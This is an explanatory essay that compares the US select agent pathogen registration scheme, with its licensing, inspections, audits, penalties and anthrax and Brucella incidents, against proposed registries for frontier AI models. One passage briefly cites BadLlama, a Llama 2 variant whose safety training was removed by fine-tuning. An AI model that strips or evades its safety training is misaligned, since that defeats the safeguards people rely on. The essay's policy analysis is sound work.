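# What pathogen registries teach about registering frontier AI models

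## How pathogen registration works, and what registering an AI model would mean

Since 2003, laboratories in the United States have needed a government certificate to hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on an official list of those that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the scheme, called the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). At the end of 2024 there were 230 certificate holders, or registered entities, according to the program's annual report for that year. Academic institutions made up 36% of them, state and local government laboratories 29% and companies 17%.

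People who want governments to keep a similar record of the most powerful AI models have cited pathogen laboratories as a precedent. The question is whether lists, certificates and inspections can keep track of a dangerous technology without stifling work on it. As APHIS (2005) explains in the preamble to its final rule, the 2002 law behind the pathogen scheme required the agriculture secretary both to set safety and security standards and to keep the agents available for research, education and other legitimate purposes. The scheme has more than twenty years of inspections, accidents and rule changes behind it. AI registration has very little history, so most of the evidence has to come from the pathogen scheme.

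### From tracking shipments to controlling possession

The government began by tracking shipments. CDC's *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)*, a guide for laboratories from the scheme's first years, traces the select agent list back to an October 1996 rule that named about 40 viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins. Laboratories had to register with CDC before transferring any of them, but a laboratory that kept a culture and never shipped it did not have to register.

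In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law that October, restricted who could possess select agents and made it a crime to hold them without a peaceful purpose. In June 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act extended the existing controls on transferring select agents to cover possessing and using them.

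At first, anyone holding a listed agent only had to notify the health department by September 10, 2002, or the agriculture department by October 11. The agencies published full rules that December, and these took effect in February 2003. Background checks on laboratory staff took longer than the agencies had allowed for, so in November 2003 APHIS and CDC amended their rules to let them issue provisional certificates while the Attorney General's office finished checking people who had already sent in their papers. The permanent rules date from March 2005.

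### One laboratory, from application to renewal

A university laboratory that wants to start work on *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, first checks the federal list of regulated agents and toxins. The current rule text is *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. It has 36 entries for agents that threaten human health and eight for "overlap" agents that threaten both people and animals. The Department of Agriculture keeps further lists for livestock and crops. When officials drew up the health list, they had to weigh how exposure affects people, how contagious or potent the agent is, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. *Y. pestis* is on the list, so the laboratory needs a certificate whatever it plans to do with the bacterium. The rules also cover genetically modified versions of listed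 agents and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Most of the duties don't apply to toxins below a set quantity per principal investigator, such as 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin.

The university then submits an application, known as Form 1. In it, the university describes its facility, names the agents it wants, lists everyone who will have access, and explains what work they will do and in which rooms. It also appoints a Responsible Official, who must have authority to act for the university and be physically present at the site. CDC advised early applicants to choose someone who did not personally work with the agents, to avoid a conflict of interest. The laboratory must also write security, biosafety and incident response plans.

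Everyone with access must pass a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by a unit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The unit looks for legal bars such as a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, or unlawful presence in the country. An approval lasts three years. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, counting renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people as barred. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded.

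Inspectors visit the university to compare its rooms and documents with the application, and the Federal Select Agent Program issues a certificate only once the laboratory meets every requirement. Of the seven new applications the program approved in 2024, one had arrived that year and another had been pending since 2019. Applicants presumably cause some of the delay themselves, since an unfinished laboratory cannot pass.

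According to the eCFR text, the certificate covers only one physical location, named agents and specified activities, for at most three years. The university has to meet the rules for every agent on its certificate, even one it does not currently hold. It must also get approval before it changes anything, whether a room, a Responsible Official or the aim of a project. In 2024 the programme reviewed and approved 960 such amendments, or about four for each registered entity, and 551 of them modified the description of existing work. Much of the work of running this registry is therefore keeping existing entries accurate.

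Suppose the laboratory now wants a plague strain from a colleague in another state. It must get authorisation before anything ships, and its certificate must already name the agent. The authorisation lapses after 30 days. The laboratory must confirm arrival within two business days, and alert the agencies if the package is more than 48 hours late.

Certain experiments need separate approval. The laboratory would have to ask before deliberately making the plague bacterium resistant to a drug, if the bacterium is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The other restricted experiments involve hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19, or genes for the most lethal toxins. Only two requests in 2024 met the definition of a restricted experiment, both for recombinant botulinum neurotoxin, and the programme approved both.

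During the work, the laboratory keeps an inventory of its stored agents and a log of everyone who enters the area. If a vial goes missing or a worker may have inhaled an agent, the university must tell CDC or APHIS immediately and send a written report within seven days. The programme counts any occupational exposure or escape from primary containment as a "release", even if nobody falls ill. Before the certificate expires, inspectors return for a renewal review of all the registered rooms and documents. To leave the scheme, a laboratory must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered entity.

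Plague also belongs to Tier 1, the group of agents that officials judge to carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Tier 1 status adds security requirements aimed largely at insiders. The university must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards, and staff must have a way to report concerns about themselves and each other. The university also needs at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they do. The rules for smallpox also require a perimeter fence and Top Secret clearances. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered entities held a certificate for at least one Tier 1 agent.

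### Exclusions and exemptions

These rules allow both exclusions and exemptions, which are easy to confuse. An exclusion takes a material outside the rules, usually because it is an attenuated strain (one that has lost much of its power to cause disease) that officials have decided does not pose a severe threat. CDC's early examples included TC-83, a vaccine strain of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, and the MP-12 strain of Rift Valley fever virus. An exemption releases a holder from registration, on conditions, while the material stays regulated. For example, a hospital laboratory that finds plague in a patient's sample needs no certificate, but it must report the finding immediately, keep the sample secure, and destroy it or send it to a registered laboratory within seven days.

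In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 reports of agents that laboratories had identified through diagnosis or verification. A substantial share came from laboratories with no certificate, so the government has some record of agents found in unregistered laboratories. It generally has no such record for excluded strains, because any number of laboratories may grow one without reporting it.

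### A register that works as a licence

The 2002 count of pathogen holders was a notification. Holders reported their possession once, and nobody assessed their laboratories. CDC distinguished this from registration, in which the applicant had to certify that its facility met the safety and security standards. In everyday use, "registration" can also mean something less demanding, as when a company gives its name and address and an office records them. Licensing goes further than registration because it determines in advance who may carry on an activity at all and allows that permission to be withdrawn.

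One way to tell a licence from a register is that the office issuing a licence can refuse somebody who has filled in the whole form truthfully. By that test, registration under the select agent programme is a licence, and it covers a place, a set of agents and a programme of work. Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody without an exemption may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate, which may depend on the result of an inspection. Officials can refuse, suspend or revoke the certificate if the laboratory falls short of the rules, or if they decide that public health and safety require it. A refusal or revocation stands during an appeal.

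The people who cite this scheme as a precedent for AI mostly want something lighter. Any harm the scheme has done to research comes from a package of background checks, inspections, locks and prior approvals, so it would probably overstate the burden of filing a form about an AI model. Likewise, if the scheme has made laboratories safer, there is no reason to credit the list alone.

### What developers would put in a model registry

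A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which developers can calculate from their hardware and how long it ran. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves; the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation trains a second model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first. Models produced by either method are called derivative models.

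*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register generative models above a threshold of size and capability. The threshold would be near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. The law would prohibit deploying an unregistered model or using its services, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

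They give several reasons for doing this. Governments know only what companies choose to disclose, and a registry would show who is building what. Officials would gain expertise and could more easily enforce existing law, such as export controls. Registration would also separate scrupulous developers from those who evade it and "merit further scrutiny". This last claim is weaker than it looks, because a register lists only those who complied. Finding the others takes an independent source of information, such as an inspector, an informant or a customer who checks.

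McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. They define a registry as a central government database of frontier models, holding commercial and safety-relevant facts about the models and those who deploy them. It would serve to monitor the technology, help enforce rules, inform new ones and build expertise in government. A developer's entry would include:

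- who the developer is and how to reach it
- the model's size, training compute and general architecture
- the amount and types of training data
- whether the weights, data or code are open
- the hardware used and the security around the model
- the results of the developer's own safety and capability tests, and how it monitors the model after release

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, then confirm or correct its entry twice a year. Closely related versions could share an entry as a model family. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover. Some places have since required some of these disclosures by law, but no law follows the whole design.

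McKernon and colleagues say the registry should carry no licensing requirement or mandatory safety standards, because they think the science of AI safety is too immature to determine what the standards should be. They nonetheless list the select agent programme among their examples of registries, though it is not of this kind. Hadfield and colleagues also describe registration as a step before any licensing. But in their scheme, a developer that files deceptively can lose its registration, and nobody may then lawfully use its model. This makes registration somewhat like a licence, though it would make no practical difference to honest developers.

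The two systems also require registration at different times. The plague laboratory needs its certificate before it receives the first vial. Under McKernon and colleagues' design, a company could train a model, test it and use it internally indefinitely before filing anything. They accept that a model could do harm in that period if its weights were stolen or the company lost control of it during testing. They still prefer later registration because early entries would be less reliable and many experimental models never reach the public. Whether that is a reasonable trade-off depends on whether most of the danger begins with public access.

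### Where the two schemes correspond

The AI counterpart of a listed agent is a covered model, which the law requires its developer to register. Officials list a pathogen by name after judging what it can do. Most AI proposals instead rely on a numerical proxy for capability. McKernon and colleagues favor a proxy because they consider direct tests of capability inadequate, and they offer 10^26 FLOP of training compute as one example. The closest equivalent in the pathogen rules is the milligram limit for toxins. But a milligram of botulinum neurotoxin is as poisonous now as it was in 2003, whereas improved methods keep raising the capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute.

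An excluded strain corresponds, though less closely, to a derivative model that falls outside registration. Under the eCFR text, an excluded strain comes back under the rules if someone manipulates it to restore or enhance its virulence. AI models can be altered in a similar way. McKernon and colleagues point to BadLlama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 from which researchers had removed the safety training by further fine-tuning. But a derivative model may well be stronger than its parent, whereas an attenuated strain is by definition weaker. Open weights also move without a courier or a recipient's certificate, so an agency has no shipment to authorise.

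For an AI model, the equivalent of a lab inspection would be an audit of what the developer filed. A select agent inspector can check a lab's inventory against the contents of its freezers, and its security plan against its doors. An auditor could check reported compute against hardware records, and McKernon and colleagues propose requiring the reported figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment. If the registry sets no safety standards, however, the auditor can establish only whether the entry is accurate, so a developer that truthfully reported poor security would pass.

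Registration rules also have to be kept current. Officials review the list of select agents every two years, and would have to revise an AI threshold in much the same way. The latest completed revision, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, was proposed in January 2024 and became final that December. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. On those figures, if an AI threshold were revised at the same pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would have fallen by more than half between the proposal and the final rule.

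## What official statistics and audits show about inspection and enforcement

The agencies that run the pathogen licensing scheme publish counts of inspections, accidents and sanctions, and government auditors have examined the agencies themselves since the scheme's first years. The counts are reassuring about how well licensing works, but the audits are much less so. Officials have since carried out most of the auditors' recommendations.

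### The programme's own numbers

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program made 196 inspections that year, fewer than one for each of its 230 registered entities. Of these inspections, 141 were verification inspections, which focus on the parts of a registration most likely to have problems and often check whether a laboratory has fixed problems found on an earlier visit. Officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations. At the end of December, the oldest pending application dated from 2022.

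In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One of the missing items was found after the FBI had been notified. The other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as not updating the inventory after someone used up or destroyed a sample. A theft by an insider might at first look like the same kind of error.

Releases were far more common, with 273 reports. Unregistered laboratories sent in 190 of these (70%), and registered laboratories sent in the other 83. Nobody fell ill after the releases, but 945 people received health services such as blood tests, symptom monitoring or preventive antibiotics, and 876 of them (93%) were at unregistered laboratories.

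A difference in the work probably explains much of the gap between registered and unregistered laboratories, so these figures don't prove that certificates keep laboratories safe. A registered laboratory usually knows what is in its vials and handles them in containment. A hospital laboratory may culture a feverish patient's blood sample on an open bench because nobody suspects anything unusual. If the culture turns out to be *Brucella*, everyone who was in the room may need antibiotics. The programme's examples of how releases happen include open-bench work on samples that laboratories only later identify as select agents. Such work would also explain why the unregistered laboratories had between four and five people each who needed health services, compared with fewer than two at the registered ones.

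The counts also don't give a failure rate for either group, because the annual report has no denominator, such as the number of procedures or hours of work. The 83 reports from registered laboratories come to about one for every three entities, but a campus with a dozen laboratories and a company with one freezer each count as a single entity. For unregistered laboratories, the closest denominator is the number of select agents they identified in patients, animals and other samples, roughly 360 in 2024. That would mean more than one release for every two identifications. The true proportion is probably lower, since a hospital may pass a suspicious culture to a registered laboratory, which then makes the identification and files the report.

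Self-reported totals are also hard to interpret, because a laboratory that reports every splash looks worse than one that reports nothing. The Federal Select Agent Program agreed with the reporting laboratories that 42 of the releases had carried little or no risk of exposure, and its breakdown suggests that all 42 reports came from registered entities. If so, about half of registered entities' reports were precautionary. If the total rose next year, that alone wouldn't show whether laboratories had become more careless or more willing to report.

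The programme also says that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness or death among the general public. This is some evidence in the programme's favour, but it does not cover illness among the workers, and serious outbreaks from laboratories are rare enough that a poorly run scheme could also go two decades without one.

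The Federal Select Agent Program's own speed is easier to measure, since it holds all the dates. It aims to send each laboratory a final inspection report, which tells the laboratory what it needs to fix, within 30 business days. According to its 2025 summary, published in June 2026, the programme issued 164 final reports in an average of 19 business days, 88% of them on time. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were delayed by a lapse in funding for the two departments between October 1 and November 12. In the previous three years, every report went out on time. In 2016, about 27% of CDC's reports missed the target, and the slowest took 224 business days.

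### Five elements of effective oversight

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has returned to these laboratories repeatedly. Its broadest assessment of the select agent programme is GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). The auditors began with five elements of effective oversight that they had earlier applied to nuclear safety and to oil and gas, where accidents are unlikely but can do damage far beyond the site:

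- independence, meaning that the overseer is structurally separate from those it oversees
- the ability to perform reviews, meaning access to sites and enough working knowledge to check compliance
- technical expertise, meaning enough staff who can judge safety and security
- transparency, meaning that the people most affected can get key information
- enforcement authority, meaning clear and sufficient power to make holders comply

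They then compared these elements with the programme's rules, checklists, inspection data and enforcement records. They interviewed inspectors, senior officials and representatives of 18 registered laboratories. They also worked with the National Academy of Sciences to bring 18 experts together for two days. GAO gave no numerical scores, and it chose the laboratories to show a range of views rather than to form a representative sample, so its method was better suited to finding weaknesses than to measuring how common they were.

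GAO found shortcomings under all five headings and issued 11 recommendations, all of which it has since marked as implemented. This means that the auditors accepted the actions the agencies took, but it does not show that laboratories became safer. In a couple of cases, the action was narrower than the original criticism.

### Inspectors inside the agencies they inspect

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that hold select agents, so they are subject to the rules they enforce. In 2003, CDC tried to separate the two roles somewhat by moving its half of the programme into an office with no registered laboratories. In 2012, the agencies agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they agreed that CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture.

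APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later in 2015. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment, and the programme had no procedure for catching the mistake. Many of the experts GAO consulted doubted that an agency could ever oversee itself with full independence. Programme officials saw advantages in overseeing their own agencies' laboratories, because inspectors could consult agency scientists about unfamiliar equipment and CDC's emergency office could respond quickly to an accident.

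In December 2017 CDC and APHIS adopted a joint procedure under which each leads inspections of the other's laboratories, and they now check before and after each visit that this is followed. The new rule is narrower than the one APHIS had broken, since within the Department of Agriculture it covers only laboratories that APHIS owns. It would apparently allow one of the three 2015 inspections, which was of a laboratory owned by a different part of the department. An outside review in 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence. According to GAO, the programme had acted on a number of them by September 2020, and an official said an independent board would assess the risks from then on. The programme remains inside CDC and APHIS.

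Auditors had complained about divided oversight for years. GAO reported in *Overlap and Duplication* (2013) that more than one federal agency had inspected about 15% of registered entities within a two-year period. Most of the overlapping inspections were at larger entities. The inspecting agencies included CDC, APHIS and the departments of Transportation, Homeland Security and Defense. The Department of Transportation's inspections generally covered different matters, so not every overlap was wasteful. GAO later credited the departments with addressing the duplication.

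In its 2009 report *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO warned that federal oversight partly depended on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents. It recommended that the government name one body to determine how many high-containment laboratories the country needed and what risk they posed together. GAO again called the system fragmented and self-policing in July 2014, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In later testimony, GAO told Congress that the United States had still not named such a body. A licensing office can approve each laboratory on its merits even if nobody has decided whether the total is sensible.

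### What inspectors look for

In its earliest audits, the Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (USDA OIG) concluded that APHIS had not done enough to ensure that every holder registered. APHIS had not reconciled the notifications of possession it received in October 2002, so a laboratory could have declared its pathogens and then never registered. Early audits also faulted APHIS for lacking a consistent and thorough inspection structure. By November 2012, when USDA OIG reported on a follow-up audit, APHIS had introduced new controls, including closer review of laboratories' security plans.

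The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reported on 15 universities in its *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations*. All 15 had appointed the required Responsible Official, but 11 had at least one weakness in their inventories, access controls, security plans, training or emergency plans that could have let an agent go missing. Appointing an official and completing a form evidently did not guarantee that a university's controls worked. The universities generally agreed to fix the weaknesses. After a further audit of eight entities, CDC showed HHS OIG that it had resolved the recommendations to all of them.

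HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) found that CDC had largely met its goal of inspecting each laboratory once from 2013 to 2015, but had missed a second inspection target. CDC's inspectors recorded at least one observation, meaning a departure from the rules, in every inspection. A companion review, HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018), examined the inspections that laboratories carry out on themselves. HHS OIG regards these as a critical safeguard and thought CDC could do more to make them effective.

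Experts and laboratory staff told GAO that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and comparing them with inventories. The experts said these counts offered little protection against theft, because an insider could take a small sample and grow more of it elsewhere without changing the number of vials. Other laboratories described reviews of records in which "Rob" had to match the registered name "Robert". Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and the serious recent incidents had all involved safety. Some experts thought the programme had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures worked, such as those for killing a pathogen before shipping it.

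APHIS officials gave several reasons for focusing on security over safety. Congress had created the scheme in response to terrorism, and they feared that moving too far towards safety would distract from that purpose. They also said security was easier to inspect, because an inspector can see whether a door has a lock but needs observation and expertise to judge whether people carry out a procedure safely. Finally, they held that laboratories were responsible for their own procedures. These are fair points about the inspectors' job, but they amount to admitting that inspections focused most on what was easiest to verify.

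CDC had already recognised part of the problem in its 2015 internal review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, which observed that laboratories had no standard process for identifying their riskiest activities. The review also called for the programme to search its inspection data for links between findings and risk, but two years later officials told GAO they still lacked the tools to do this. HHS OIG suggested adding factors such as past losses and releases to CDC's risk scores.

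GAO recommended that the agencies identify which laboratory activities carry the highest risks and focus inspections on them. By September 2020 the programme was scheduling inspections using two scores for each entity. One reflects the entity's size and the agents on its certificate, and the other reflects its past compliance problems, including suspensions and severe findings. GAO accepted this. The scores should help officials choose which laboratory to visit, but because they rank entities rather than activities, they are less useful for deciding which procedures to watch during a visit.

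### Staff and workload

Most laboratory representatives thought the inspectors were competent and their reports generally fair, but there were too few inspectors. In August 2017, CDC had seven vacancies among its 51 inspector positions, and APHIS had 11 positions, up from seven in 2015. Inspectors commonly spent 30 to 50% of their time travelling, and some at APHIS spent more. GAO found that one APHIS security specialist had also taken on inspecting ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping, though he had no background in them. APHIS hired a facilities specialist in August 2017.

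The shortage slowed research as well as inspections. Simple changes to a registration took weeks or months, and major ones could take a year or more. One laboratory said it had lost a grant while waiting. In the 2016 fiscal year, CDC had about $21 million and APHIS about $5.5 million to run the whole programme. That is roughly $96,000 for each of the 276 laboratories registered at the end of that year, a useful figure for estimating the cost of a registry that checks what holders file.

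GAO wanted the two agencies to plan their workforce together. The agencies assessed their training needs in December 2017 and had joint courses for new and experienced inspectors by September 2020. They also began using their shared database to move staff to where the work was. Inspection reports were issued on time from 2022 to 2024, which suggests that the backlog at least has gone, although the number of registered entities had also fallen by then.

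### What stays secret

The programme does not tell the public or other laboratories where registered laboratories are, which agents they hold or what rules they have broken. Federal law also limits what people can obtain through freedom of information requests. The agencies published their first annual report only in 2016, 13 years after the rules took effect, and it gave totals without naming laboratories. In June 2016, CDC officials reported 34 incidents of mishandled pathogens that even congressional investigators had not known about, according to *CDC deadly pathogen labs could be safer, OIG report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

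Opinions differ on whether this is too much secrecy. Many of the laboratories GAO interviewed thought the public already received enough information, and a list of buildings that hold anthrax would clearly interest people who might misuse it. The case for secrecy is weaker for accounts of what went wrong, which the programme could publish without naming the laboratory. Several laboratories wanted such accounts so that they could learn from each other's accidents. In May 2018 the agencies agreed to share common violations and their causes, common equipment failures and good practices, and GAO counted its recommendation as met. Outsiders still could not use these summaries to check how the programme had treated a particular laboratory.

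### The enforcement ladder

Officials who find a violation can choose from a series of increasingly severe responses, and they do not have to take them in order. They can also refer a case for a civil penalty without taking action against the laboratory's certificate, and some referrals end with only a notice of violation.

| Step | What happens | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | The laboratory volunteers a plan for fixing systemic faults, and officials monitor it | Two laboratories had plans in 2024, one of them since 2020 |
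| Suspension or revocation | The laboratory stops some or all of its select agent work until it fixes the fault, or loses its certificate | Ten laboratories from 2003 to 2016; none in 2024 |
| Civil penalty | HHS OIG or the APHIS investigators can seek up to $500,000 per violation from a laboratory and $250,000 from an individual | At least 22 settlements with HHS OIG since 2004, worth about $2.6 million together |
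| Criminal referral | The FBI investigates; a conviction can bring up to five years in prison | Officials notified the FBI of 14 matters in 2024, nine of them losses |

A laboratory may decline a corrective plan, but it then has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension or revocation. Referrals for civil penalties are also uncommon. Since 2015 the programme has referred between zero and seven entities a year, and in 2024 it referred one, over its inventory and records. FBI notifications are a poor guide to crime, since the 14 in 2024 included a phishing email and a trespasser who never reached a registered room. The annual report does not include the number of prosecutions.

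The penalty record is more informative, because HHS OIG has published short descriptions of its settlements. Its *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* lists 11 from 2004 to 2007, and a later HHS OIG list adds six from 2008 to 2011. The 17 settlements totaled $2.15 million. Two-thirds of that came from two settlements, $1 million from a Texas university and $450,000 from a California laboratory whose shipments had leaked. The median was $50,000, a tenth of the maximum for a single violation. The lists identify each party only by its state and type, and every party denied liability.

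Some of these settlements concerned registration, the most basic duty in the scheme. A Minnesota corporation paid $12,000 after allegedly holding a select agent for 16 months without registering, and a Pennsylvania corporation paid $15,000 for unregistered possession. For a company of any size, $12,000 may well be less than the cost of complying. A Missouri company paid $110,000 after allegedly making three unauthorised transfers and filing papers that described two of them as not yet made. A Wisconsin university paid $40,000 even though it had reported its own unapproved experiments and cooperated fully. Small penalties may do little to deter holders who hope to stay unnoticed, and any penalty gives honest holders some reason to hesitate before reporting.

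Later cases follow the same pattern. In August 2017 HHS OIG settled with a Utah laboratory for $250,000 and a Michigan laboratory for $55,000. Each had allegedly given access to an unapproved person whom officials later identified as legally barred from handling select agents. In 2018 a Florida company paid HHS OIG $100,000 over a toxin it had sent to an unregistered recipient. A Florida laboratory paid $50,000, partly for allegedly failing to report a missing agent. In December 2022 HHS OIG accepted $30,000 from a Wisconsin laboratory over two people without current approvals.

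No federal laboratory has paid a fine. When GAO asked why, HHS OIG said it had decided not to fine federal laboratories because the government would only be paying itself and other measures worked better. APHIS said it would consider fining them but had not done so by 2017. GAO also pointed out that only one of the ten suspensions or revocations up to 2016 involved a federal laboratory. This is weak evidence of favouritism. Federal bodies made up 13% of registered entities in 2024, so equal treatment would produce about one in ten.

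GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined cases in which laboratories handled or shipped pathogens as harmless without having killed them. The programme had referred various laboratories to investigators over such failures, but it did not refer two 2014 incidents at laboratories run by its own parent, the health department. GAO found no written criteria that could have justified the difference. CDC's internal review had found the existing sanctions limited and hard to match to the seriousness of a violation. In September 2017 the programme finalised guidance that grades violations by severity and sets out the options for each grade. It added procedures for suspensions, revocations and corrective plans the following spring. GAO has closed its recommendations on these issues as implemented.

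### Good compliance or weak enforcement

The Federal Select Agent Program treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. There is some independent reason to agree. Inspectors visit often, and in February 2017 officials decided to make all verification inspections unannounced, so laboratories have little chance to fix problems before one. When inspectors find a violation that needs urgent action, they must tell the laboratory within ten business days. In 2025 they issued two such warnings and 164 final inspection reports. If dangerous violations were common and officials were declining to punish them, there would probably be more warnings. But the programme grades its own findings, so the number of warnings depends partly on how strict its inspectors choose to be.

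Few sanctions could also mean that the programme settles for promises to improve. HHS OIG found that every CDC inspection from 2013 to 2015 identified at least one departure from the rules, but this is only weak evidence for that reading. An out-of-date training record and an unlocked freezer would each count as one departure, and most regulators ask for a correction before imposing a fine. The programme's power over certificates may also reduce the need for penalties. A laboratory needs official approval to renew its registration or start a new project, which gives it a strong reason to fix faults before its registration is suspended. A registry without that power would have to rely more on fines.

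Neither reading accounts for violations that inspectors never find. The programme knew of ten incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and GAO found 11 more. Some of those 11 may already have been in the programme's files, unrecognised, because its reporting form had no place to mark this kind of failure until November 2017. Officials had therefore recognised fewer than half of the known cases, and GAO concluded that the true total was unknown. One military laboratory mistakenly sent out live anthrax for 12 years before anyone noticed. During that time, even a strict enforcement policy would not have led to sanctions for those shipments.

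On this evidence, compliance is probably good where inspectors look closely, as with locks, inventories and personnel approvals, and much less certain for laboratory procedures. The number of suspensions is not enough to establish how well laboratories comply. It would help more if the programme published how many violations inspectors found, how serious they were, and how many of the accidents that later came to light happened at laboratories that had recently passed an inspection.

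## Investigations of laboratory failures and unregistered material

Inspection counts and fines cover only the failures that officials know about. Other failures have come to light by accident or through outsiders, and investigators have then worked out what happened. The cases fall into four kinds:

- not reported: the laboratory knew about an infection or accident and did not tell the programme
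- wrongly classified: staff believed that dangerous material was harmless, and handled or shipped it accordingly
- lost from inventory: a sample stayed in storage after everyone who knew about it had left or forgotten
- never registered: the holder worked outside the scheme altogether

### Texas A&M's unreported infections

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to airborne *Brucella*. She was ill for weeks before doctors identified the cause. That spring, blood tests on three other workers showed signs of exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Both organisms were select agents at the time, so the university should have told CDC about each episode immediately.

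The university reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, about 14 months after the exposure. By then the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, had requested the university's records under the state's public information law. The Q fever results also became public through a records request two months later. CDC suspended all of the university's select agent work at the end of June, and a closer inspection found further violations, including work with agents by people who lacked approval. In 2008 the university agreed to pay HHS OIG $1 million.

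The university had some excuse for hesitating over the Q fever results. A positive antibody test can reflect contact with the organism years earlier, so it does not always mean that something went wrong in the laboratory. The university had no excuse for hesitating over the *Brucella* infection, because the researcher had fallen ill and been diagnosed.

In January 2024, CDC proposed defining "release" in the rules. The definition would cover occupational exposures and breaches in protective equipment while an agent is present. A laboratory would have to report a torn glove without first establishing whether anyone had been infected. This would remove much of the uncertainty, though it would not stop a laboratory from hiding an infection it had already recognised.

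### Live anthrax that staff believed was dead

In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing whether a mass spectrometer could quickly identify dangerous species of bacteria from their proteins. The instrument was in a laboratory with lower containment, so a scientist had to kill the bacteria before moving them. The scientist treated anthrax bacteria with acid, using a method that colleagues had developed for *Brucella*. Anthrax bacteria are harder to kill because they form spores, dormant cells that can survive drying, heat and many chemicals.

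The laboratory spread some of the treated material on culture plates. After 24 hours nothing had grown, so it passed the rest to colleagues who worked without the protection that live anthrax requires. A week later, a staff member noticed bacteria growing on one of the plates. If the laboratory had discarded that plate right after the 24-hour result, it might never have learned of the mistake.

CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of staff, and nobody fell ill. In its own report that July, CDC concluded that exposure was unlikely but not impossible. The material that left the laboratory had spent a full day in the acid, compared with only ten minutes for the bacteria on the plate. CDC attributed the incident to the lack of a written and reviewed plan for the experiment, and noted that a harmless strain would have served the same purpose. A routine inspection would probably have missed such an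 improvised experiment. CDC closed the laboratory and stopped all transfers out of its high-containment laboratories while it reviewed their procedures.

A much longer-running failure came to light in May 2015, when a Maryland company grew live bacteria from a sample of anthrax spores that were supposed to be dead. The sample came from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which supplied killed spores to laboratories for work such as testing detectors. According to GAO, the Department of Defense then discovered that one of its laboratories had been sending out live anthrax for 12 years, to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. Nobody became infected.

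Dugway used radiation to kill the spores and then tested each batch for survivors, but a batch with live spores could still pass. As a simplified example, suppose a tube holds ten billion spores and the radiation kills all but one in a billion, leaving about ten alive. A technician then takes 5% of the tube and tries to grow bacteria from it. Each survivor has a 95% chance of staying in the tube, so the test has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. Testing 10% of the tube would reduce that to about 35%. A customer who received a tenth of the tube would get one live spore on average, which may be why so few recipients noticed anything.

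A Defense Department review in July 2015 found weaknesses in Dugway's procedure for killing spores. The site irradiated large, concentrated batches and tested only a small share of each, soon after irradiation, when damaged spores might not yet have recovered enough to grow. No agreed scientific standard existed for the radiation dose or the test, so military laboratories had developed their own methods. When investigators retested the batches still in Dugway's stock, more than half contained live spores.

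The register could not have revealed any of this. Dugway had a certificate for anthrax, so its entry was correct throughout. The rules apply to live agents, and Dugway treated a batch as exempt once it passed its test. It could then ship the batch without authorisation, and the recipients needed no certificate. Any registry that lets holders exempt their own material by testing it depends on how good those tests are.

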